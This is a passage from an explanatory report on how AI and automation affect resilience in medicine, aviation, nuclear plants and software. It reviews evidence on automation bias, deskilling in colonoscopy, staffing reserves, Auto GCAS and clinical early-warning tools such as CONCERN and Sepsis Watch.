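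Explanations may therefore be worth adding only in some settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support, and recommends measuring how well people perform and recover from errors, in addition to how much they trust the system. Users can badly misjudge whether AI is helping them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

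### How an average can hide rare harm

The nurses' results do not mean that the tool would make the average patient worse off. If every prediction were either at its best or at its most misleading, participants' ratings would improve on average as long as the algorithm was at its best in more than about 59% to 69% of cases. The dermatologists' gains and losses give a similar threshold of 70%, which many tools would easily exceed.

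But points on a concern scale don't measure harm, and wrong advice can do much more harm than right advice prevents. Suppose an AI advises on 100 patients and is right about 95 of them. Each time it is right, it prevents one unit of harm, perhaps an hour's delay in treatment, for a total of 95 units. If each of the five wrong cases causes 19 units of harm, they cancel out the whole benefit. With the same 95% accuracy, the AI would reduce total harm by 45 units if each wrong case caused 10, and increase it by 105 if each caused 40.

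A missed emergency can easily do more than 19 times as much harm as an hour's delay. The hospital also has to count only the harm that the advice adds. If the nurse would have made the same mistake without the AI in two of the five cases, the advice caused only three of the mistakes, and each of those could do almost 32 times as much harm as an hour's delay before the harm cancelled out the benefit.

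The example also assumes that the hospital cares only about the total. At 10 units of harm per wrong case, the average patient benefits, but five patients bear 50 units between them so that the other 95 can save one each. People may reasonably disagree about whether this is acceptable, but they can't discuss it if the hospital reports only an average.

### How far the nurse experiment can be trusted

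The sample is large for this kind of research. Most of the lab's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. But nearly everyone in this sample was a student, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people resist wrong AI advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that found 13 studies separating correct from incorrect advice, reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Experienced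 nurses would probably have resisted the misleading predictions more often than the students did, but not every time.

The simulation could have exaggerated the harm because participants couldn't walk over to a patient, talk to him or call a colleague, as the nurse on the night shift could. But they also looked at one patient at a time, which could have understated the harm, since a busy nurse may have only a moment to question a score. Participants rated their concern about each patient but didn't act on it, so we can't tell from the experiment how many patients would have come to harm.

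The study tested one algorithm and one way of displaying its output. A large red bar may be unusually hard to ignore, so a plainer display might have had a weaker effect. Participants saw only ten cases each, so they had little time to learn the algorithm's faults. A nurse who used the same tool for a year might discover that it handled, for example, slow changes in heart rate poorly, but only if she found out what happened to her patients and the tool failed often enough for her to see a pattern.

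The researchers also developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people and AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and they use the experiment's results to argue for this method. Their stake in the method is a reason for other teams to repeat the experiment, although several of the other studies already support similar conclusions.

### What more accurate AI would change

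Today's best models are much more accurate than many of the systems in these experiments. In the invented example, advice that is right in 99 of 100 cases would be worthwhile on average as long as the one wrong case lost fewer than 99 units. If the advice were right in 999 of 1,000 cases, the limit would be 999 units.

Better accuracy may also make people less likely to catch the errors that remain, because they have less reason to check. The number of errors that get through depends on both. The rates in this table are invented:

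| Wrong advice per 1,000 cases | Share of errors that staff catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 30 | 20% | 24 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Cutting a model's errors from 50 to 30 can make patients less safe if staff used to catch most of the errors and no longer do, but a large enough cut makes patients safer even if staff catch none. This is a reason not to worry too much about automation bias, since sufficiently accurate advice could do more good than vigilance.

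The same argument gives a reason to doubt that a person should make the final decision. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources, so those with access to it gained very little of its advantage. A hospital that cared only about the average result on such cases might do better to let the model decide.

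However, a total of ten errors doesn't show which patients they affect. If the errors are scattered among minor complaints, the hospital has little to worry about. If they are concentrated among unusual emergencies, or all happen on the same night because of a fault in the lab data, the only protection left will be staff who have stopped catching errors.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if they come from a language model that sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* says such fluency could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

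## Does relying on AI use up skill, staffing and spare capacity over time?

The experiments on AI advice lasted minutes or hours, so they didn't measure what happens to a ward after five years with the same tool. Resilience engineers worry about three slow changes. The nurses may lose skills they no longer practise. The hospital may decide that the tool lets it run the ward with fewer nurses. Or it may keep the nurses and give them more patients.

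All of this could happen while the tool works well. Managers might not notice, because staff would need the skill, the extra nurse or the spare hour only when the tool failed. These losses also need different remedies, since practice can restore a skill but can't make up for a shortage of staff.

### Skills that nobody practises

The argument about skill goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate a job partly because they think people do it unreliably. They then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation, which may be harder than the original job. These people also get less practice because the automation does the routine work. As automation becomes more advanced, more may depend on people who are out of practice.

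Reed's talk for software engineers, *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, reviews Bainbridge's main points. Manual skills fade without use. People also need a working knowledge of a system to invent a new response when the old ones fail. The first people to supervise an automated system usually ran it by hand before, so they have skills the next generation won't get the chance to learn. If Bainbridge is right, an automated plant could do well for decades and then get into trouble as its older staff retire. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

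Aviation has long experience of this with older automation. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an industry safety reference, warns that flying skills can decline without practice, and that some airlines make this worse by discouraging manual flying. Pilots who always let the automation control engine thrust can also lose the habit of checking their speed. In SKYbrary's example, a Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after its crew failed to notice that the engines were at idle during the approach. Those pilots presumably still knew how to read a speed display, so it helps to distinguish a lost habit from a lost ability.

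People often lose only part of a skill they stop using. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, which involved no AI, retested beginners a year after a course. They had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, but they dropped the needle a median of ten times, up from two. People with decades of practice would probably forget less.

Some skills are also safe to lose. Reed points out that hardly any programmers still write assembly language, the low-level code that compilers now produce for them. This does little harm because compilers very rarely fail in a way that requires a person to take over at once. An intensive care unit can't assume that a prediction model will fail this way so rarely.

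### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

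| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When the AI was off, they found an adenoma in six fewer patients per 100 than before they started using AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

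But the detection rate in the row for examinations with AI is unexpectedly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. In their own study, doctors with AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors' own performance had dropped so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed.

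The centres' workload had certainly changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They went from 795 examinations to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, but the researchers couldn't check this fully because they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. Doctors may also hurry when they see so many more patients. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

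Disuse is also an unlikely explanation. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, so it would be surprising if they lost much ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. This would be closer to the Amsterdam pilots' lost habit than to the beginners' dropped needles.

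The consequences for patients are unclear too. The average number of advanced adenomas, a more serious kind, hardly changed, so any extra misses were probably mostly of less advanced growths. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to come down.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

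### After the AI is gone

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

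| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden some harm. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase. The polyp measure leaves out small growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors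 missed. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors also allows a drop from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

The timing also differs. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for a hospital whose AI fails unexpectedly than for one that gives it up, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones, but without warning.

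A Japanese study is closer to that position, since it tested doctors while AI was in regular use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it at one hospital over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study doesn't rule out a small harm either.

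Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that this kind of tool is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill, at least over a few years. They leave open whether doctors search less carefully on days without AI. They also can't show what happens to the skills of doctors who learn the job with AI from the start, which was Bainbridge's concern about the next generation.

Some doctors object to calling this deskilling. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor might put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing every fold of the bowel. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff do with and without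 it. The records seem especially worthwhile, because a hospital that measures only assisted performance would not detect a decline in unassisted performance.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

People whose skills are intact can still be bad at taking over if they have lost track of what the automation was doing. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this problem. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

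Those experiments included few real operators doing realistic work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four older studies in nuclear control-room simulators and mostly did not find the effect.

In one study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when a system failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when the crew had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, but not the expected drop in performance. In another study, they tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and found that they could justify almost any ranking. The lumberjack effect is hard to apply to a control room if nobody can say which of two situations is more automated.

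A French experiment found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. But most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they didn't have to use the automation.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), the study at the centre of the dispute, did use licensed crews, who carried out procedures with different amounts of computer support. Crews with more support handled failures no worse than those with less, and they scored higher on situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on.

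Wickens and colleagues replied that the computer support never failed. A valve in the simulated plant did, and it is hardly surprising that a working procedure system doesn't hurt a crew dealing with a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the system itself would have had to stop working or recommend a wrong step. They had four other objections:

- The awareness test asked which readings were important, but not what those readings were at the time.
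- With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real effect.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve seems right in that the study can't show what happens when automation misleads a crew, as MCAS did. But many emergencies start in the plant while the computers are working, and for those the study gives some reason to think that automated procedures won't make crews worse.

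Neither side's evidence covers slow loss of skill. An operator who spends a few sessions in a simulator still has the skills learned in the years before. Researchers would have to retest the same crews after they had used automation for years to see whether it erodes those skills. The nuclear studies also tested conventional automation, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

### What happens to the time that AI saves

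AI can also create spare capacity, which ought to help when something goes wrong. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. How much this helps in an emergency depends on how the clinic uses the time saved.

Suppose ten radiologists are fully occupied reading scans for 1,000 women a week. The clinic buys an AI that saves 44% of the work, and can use the saving in three ways:

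| Choice | Radiologists | Women screened per week | Share of staff time used, with AI | Women the staff could screen without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the spare time | 10 | 1,000 | 56% | 1,000 |
| Cut staff | 6 | 1,000 | 93% | 600 |
| Screen more women | 10 | 1,700 | 95% | 1,000 |

If the AI is down for a week, the clinic that kept its spare time has no backlog. The one that cut staff has a backlog of 400 women, and the one that expanded has a backlog of 700. These figures assume the radiologists still read as quickly without AI as they did before adopting it.

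The expanded clinic has the largest backlog, but it can still do everything it did before it bought the AI, and it has screened many more women. It could postpone the extra appointments for a week. The clinic that cut staff can't do what it used to, and hiring and training four radiologists could take years. A short delay is tolerable in screening, but both choices would be much more dangerous in an intensive care unit, where the patients have already been admitted.

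Woods and Hollnagel would expect the clinic to use up its spare time. Under their law of stretched systems, organisations use any improvement to do more work or to work faster, until they are running close to capacity again. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up the reserve. A new tool frees some time, a manager with a waiting list or a tight budget finds a use for it, and after a year the new pace is normal and the clinic's plans depend on the tool.

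The Polish centres did something like this without any help from AI. When the screening programme stopped, they filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. That was reasonable, since those patients needed examinations. The law predicts that even when managers make reasonable decisions, the benefits of a tool will go into extra output, with little left in reserve.

Calling this a "law" is too strong, because a hospital can set a minimum number of nurses and keep to it when a new tool arrives. Like the theory of graceful extensibility, the law can be tested only by measuring reserves. For this law, that means measuring them before a tool arrives and again a year or two later, in teams that get the tool and teams that don't.

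There is even less direct evidence about staff cuts. The Swedish figures cover workload and cancers found, but not how many radiologists the clinics later employed. The closest evidence comes from the simulator studies of pilots flying alone, who missed warnings and made errors that a colleague would probably have caught. The second pilot looks like spare capacity on most flights, so the job is tempting to cut.

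### What software engineers report

Software teams have adopted AI faster than hospitals have, and some software engineers already complain of these pressures. Their accounts describe real work, but nobody has measured how typical they are.

In an interview for QCon San Francisco, a software conference held in November 2026, the engineering manager Andrew Hatch used a model by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In this model, an organisation operates within three limits: what it can afford, how much work its people can do, and how badly its systems can perform before the results are unacceptable. Pressure on costs and workload can push it towards the performance limit while everything still appears normal. Hatch says engineers watch performance closely because failures set off alerts, but often think about workload too late. He reports pressure to cut the cost of AI agents, to give them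 more work, and to cope with a large increase in code changes.

Reed, who coordinates the response to software failures at the company Chime, says much the same about his own job. The main effect of AI for him so far has been more incidents, because engineers are producing more code.

He also retells incidents that engineers at various companies have shared. One company was running two versions of a service, an older one written in Java and a newer one in Go. The Go version mishandled an unusual case and left some data without labels. The person who wrote it had left long before, and the team knew little Go. They asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code. It wrote no tests because nobody had asked for any, and the team struggled to review the code. Deploying it caused a second incident, which took days to clean up.

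Reed estimates that using AI made the incident two to three times longer, but says he can't prove it. Without AI, the team would have had to find a Go programmer or learn enough Go to fix the service, and either might have taken just as long. The expert had already left, so AI didn't cause the shortage of skill, but it let the team start a repair they couldn't check. Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would have looked for a Go programmer if the team had said they were relying on AI.

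People also tell stories like this one because the incident went badly. An engineer who used AI to fix a fault in five minutes has less reason to tell anyone, so a collection of these stories can't show whether AI shortens or lengthens incidents on average.

Reed also worries that teams will learn less if AI writes their incident reviews, which some engineers want because they find reviews tedious. He objects that a good review uncovers things nobody wrote down, which a summary can't include. He mentions an incident that happened because somebody came back from holiday, which he doubts an AI would have asked about. If a team's reviews are already rushed summaries, having AI write them won't make them much worse. But the team would still give up one of its few chances to learn how its own system works, and it will need that knowledge when the AI is wrong.

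### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI can also speed up one stage of a job and leave more work for the people at the next. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the people who maintain the software.

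For each reported flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Suppose a team can do this for 20 flaws a week and AI starts to find 50. The improved search saturates the team even if every report is correct. The backlog grows by 30 a week, and a dangerous flaw may wait behind dozens of trivial ones.

This does not prove that AI has made software less safe. The flaws were there before the AI found them, and an attacker could have found them too. Each real fix is an improvement. The count also includes recent reports that maintainers have had little time to deal with. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws that are not yet marked as fixed in the ledger.

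AI could still make things worse if attackers learned of a flaw before users had the fix, if maintainers neglected more important work to answer reports, or if they rushed out fixes that caused new failures. To find out, someone would need to track how long serious flaws stay open, how many of them attackers exploit, and how often a hurried fix breaks something, then compare the results with those for similar software that AI hasn't searched.

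AI can write fixes as well as find flaws, which should shorten the queue. A maintainer who understands the code can check a fix instead of writing it, and may get through many more in a week. Without that understanding, the maintainer can't judge whether the fix is right, like the team that couldn't read Go.

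## When do AI and automation make work more resilient?

Conventional autopilots tend to switch off when they can no longer control the aircraft, so the pilot may have to take over at the worst moment. Woods, a longtime critic of automation, helped design an alternative, described in *Resilient Flight Control* (Farjadian, Thomsen, Annaswamy and Woods, 2021). The pilot decides how serious a fault is and how much performance to give up, while the autopilot keeps making the fast corrections. The 2021 paper tested this arrangement only in computer simulations, but *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) tested it and a simpler one with people at the controls.

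### Measuring an aircraft's reserve

Pilots and autopilots steer by moving surfaces such as the elevator on the tail, and each surface can move only so far. The share of its range that remains is:

reserve = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the current control input and u_max is the largest possible input. If the limit is 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.4, a fifth of the range is left. At 3 units the surface is saturated.

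To score a whole flight, Eraslan and colleagues take the surface with the least reserve at each moment and average that reserve from the fault to the end of the flight. The average is a root mean square, which gives larger values more weight. They then divide by the reserve they want to keep:

capacity for manoeuvre = average reserve after the fault / desired reserve

In the first experiment, fifteen people, one of them a pilot, took over from a simple autopilot after a fault. They sat at a desktop screen and used a joystick to keep a ball inside a moving circle. Partway through, the fault made the simulated aircraft slower to respond, and a sound told the participant to take over. The researchers compared three times for playing the sound. One was when the reserve began to change much faster or slower than it ever normally did, which was 1.1 seconds after the fault.

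| Who flew after the fault | Tracking error | Jump in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | 478 | not reported |
| Person, alerted after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Person, alerted at once | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alerted by the change in reserve | 348 | 26 |

People did better than the autopilot whenever they took over. The reserve-based alert gave the smoothest handover, though its tracking error was almost the same as with the immediate alert. The late alert's score partly reflects how the researchers measured the jump. They compared the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it, and the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds after the fault.

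With a milder fault, the reserve-based alert had no such advantage. The jump was 196 with the late alert, 209 with the immediate alert and 203 with the reserve-based alert, but only three people took part.

The autopilot flying alone had the largest reserve, 8.92 compared with 7.06 for people using the reserve-based alert, but the worst tracking. Both figures are higher than the published formula allows, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. Eraslan and colleagues explain that the autopilot kept so much in reserve because it wasn't using the controls effectively. A hospital ward has the same problem if a nurse is free but nobody calls them. Tests of Woods's theory that measure reserves will also need to check that people or machines can use them.

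### Giving up some performance early

In the second arrangement, the autopilot keeps flying and the person supervises it. The designers mark the last part of the control range as a buffer. When the autopilot asks for an input inside the buffer, the person can pull it back towards the edge by choosing a setting, which the researchers call μ:

input sent = (input wanted + μ × edge of buffer) / (1 + μ)

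Suppose the autopilot commands all 3 units and the buffer starts at 2.25. If μ is 0, it gets all 3 and no range is left. If μ is 1, it gets 2.625. If μ is 4, it gets 2.4, which leaves a fifth of the range for the next fault.

With less control available, the aircraft can't follow its original commands as closely, so the system also relaxes the commands, for example by accepting a slower climb. This is called graceful command degradation, and the researchers measure it as the gap between the relaxed command and the original, divided by the size of the original. The Stockholm home-care team did much the same in the blizzard when they dropped whatever could wait.

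Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter. Two faults cut the effect of its control surfaces to 20% and then 15% of normal. Participants chose μ with a lever, and their settings kept the capacity score at 1.16, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. Two of those autopilots failed to respond properly to the second fault.

This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. The screen showed participants when each fault occurred and colour-coded its severity, and they had already practised with the best setting for each severity. The computer also supplied the damage estimate that the pilot was supposed to provide. One of the competing autopilots used a fixed μ of 50, while participants could go no higher than 20. Software given the same colour code might have chosen equally good settings.

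So the experiments support the idea that relaxing a goal early preserves control, but they don't establish that a person has to be the one to relax it. Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step and want larger studies with experienced pilots and realistic simulators. They think people and automation are probably interchangeable in routine flight, but that in a severe emergency people are better at recognising what has gone wrong and automation is better at reacting quickly.

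### Pulling up when the pilot can't

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has far more authority than these autopilots, and it has saved lives. It compares an aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it takes over, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. It is conventional automation that doesn't learn from data.

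SOFREP, a military news site, describes one of these rescues. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which went into a dive from about 17,000 feet. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover, and called again when the jet was at 10,800 feet and flying at 613 knots. Just under two seconds later it had fallen another 2,000 feet and, at that rate of descent, was at most nine seconds from the ground. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive during the instructor's third call, less than 30 seconds after the student lost control. Edwards Air Force Base reports that its test squadron met a trainee who had survived in the same way.

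The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only just begun to install the system. One had become disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other while approaching a base in the Middle East.

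These accounts come from the Air Force, which developed the system, or from publications that follow it closely. Counting a recovery as a "save" also assumes that the pilot would otherwise have died, which is almost certain for an unconscious student but less so for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time. Air Combat Command says testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure during development. A system that failed once in 560 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record.

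Auto GCAS and MCAS can both move an aircraft's nose without the pilot's command, but Auto GCAS has saved pilots, while MCAS contributed to crashes that killed them. Understanding why their outcomes differed can help explain when automation makes work more resilient.

Auto GCAS has one narrow task, and its trigger is unusually clear because the ground doesn't move and flying into it is never the right thing to do. Defence Blog says that the system protects pilots who are distracted, overloaded, incapacitated or unconscious. The same manoeuvre is right for all of them, so the system doesn't have to identify why the pilot isn't pulling up, and its designers didn't need to foresee every way a pilot could get into trouble. MCAS, by contrast, relied on one sensor to detect that the aircraft was close to a stall, and the correct response depended on whether that sensor was working.

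Auto GCAS intervenes briefly and soon returns control to the pilot, whereas MCAS kept activating. Pilots also know about Auto GCAS, and a conscious pilot can override it when it is wrong. A needless pull-up is normally safer than a needless dive, since it takes the aircraft away from the ground.

The system acts so rarely that it takes almost no flying practice away from the pilot. It could still have a hidden downside if crews relied on it and flew lower or took more risks, as the law of stretched systems would predict. To detect this, the Air Force would have to compare ground collisions per flying hour before and after it installed the system, because a count of saves wouldn't show it. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system, which suggests the Air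 Force is satisfied so far.

### Turning nurses' concern into a warning

In hospitals, some of the strongest evidence comes from a trial of CONCERN, the AI adviser that turns the pattern of nurses' checks into an hourly risk score. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the score and 37 to carry on as usual. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the score and 265 in 27,869 without it, a difference of about four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays with the score. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

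These counts leave out some deaths. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer. The risk of unexpected transfers was 25% higher with CONCERN, so the reduction in all deaths could be smaller than 36%. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and roughly 100 more transfers than expected, so the extra transfers would cancel the benefit only if nearly all of those patients died. That is unlikely, because doctors transfer patients early to treat them while they can still recover.

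CONCERN seems to help by sharing information nurses already have. A nurse may notice that a patient is paler or slower to answer before his blood pressure changes, but a doctor can't easily see her concern in the record. CONCERN shows that concern as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. A score like this might have given the Dutch resident who hung up on a nurse a reason to stay on the line.

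The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help, and the icon doesn't interrupt anyone. According to Rossetti and colleagues, the icon can show a risk up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, which gives the team time to find a bed or get a second opinion.

The model depends on nurses making and recording extra checks, so it could fail on a very busy night, when they may not do so. The trial offers some reassurance because it ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were short of staff. But each site took part for only a year, which may be too short to show whether nurses gradually visit low-scoring patients less.

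### The work between an alert and a treatment

Duke University's Sepsis Watch shows how much work it can take to make a warning useful. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat if they recognise it early. The tool uses deep learning to estimate each emergency patient's risk. According to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, the project team planned the workflow with nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who started using the tool on 5 November 2018.

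The nurses had to pass the warnings on to doctors, who were sometimes indifferent or suspicious. One nurse, Dina Sarro, says in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, she "wouldn't have a good answer". The tool had disrupted the usual flow of information and the usual relationship between nurses and doctors, and Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' response repair work. The nurses worked out how to present a risk score to a doctor who hadn't asked for one. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

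Elish and Watkins studied how staff made the tool work, so their account doesn't show how many lives it saved. But it suggests that a hospital could get much less from the same software if it left out the nurses.

Results from other hospitals are similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in use and concluded that the benefit depends as much on how staff receive and act on an alert as on how accurate the model is. For example, a sepsis tool called COMPOSER alerts nurses, and patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded that she would notify the doctor immediately.

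Only about 20% of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts were correct, but a nurse received just 1.65 alerts a month, or about 16 false alarms and four real ones a year. The model also withholds its prediction when a patient's data look too unlike the data it learned from, which is a simple way of detecting the edge of its competence envelope. In-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers had forecast from earlier trends. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the tool over the same period, so something else may have contributed.

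In another programme at 19 US hospitals, remote nurses reviewed the AI's hourly scores and contacted the local rapid response team when they were worried. Patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme.

The results for TREWS, a third sepsis tool, look even better but are harder to interpret. Among 6,877 patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Taj and colleagues judge the study at serious risk of bias because it compares patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts didn't. Clinicians may respond fastest when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

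Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them was a randomised trial. It tested an AI that reads heart traces, and 3.6% of patients died within 90 days with the tool compared with 4.3% without it. CONCERN, which is not among the nine, adds a second randomised result. A broader meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Hospitals therefore have good reason to think some warning systems save lives, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

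### Are two imperfect checkers safer than one?

One general argument for adding AI is that it doesn't need to be very good if it makes different mistakes from people. Radpour (2026) applies this argument to laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. A team had tested how well AI models spot laboratory hazards, found that none scored above 70%, and concluded that they were unsafe to use. Radpour replies that the AI would work alongside a researcher, so an accident could happen only if both missed the same hazard.

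Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI checker misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), so the checker helps a great deal even though it misses more hazards than the person does.

The calculation assumes that she looks just as hard when the AI flags nothing. Out of 100 hazards, the AI misses 30. If she still catches 80% of those, six get through. But if the lack of a flag reassures her, she will catch fewer. Suppose she acts on every hazard the AI flags and misses a share m of the ones it doesn't. The pair then misses 30 × m hazards. She would have missed 20 on her own, so the pair does worse than she would alone when m is above two thirds.

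That is a big rise from 20%, but her miss rate only has to rise on the hazards that the AI misses. If she also dismisses 10% of the AI's correct warnings, seven more hazards get through, and the threshold drops to about 43%.

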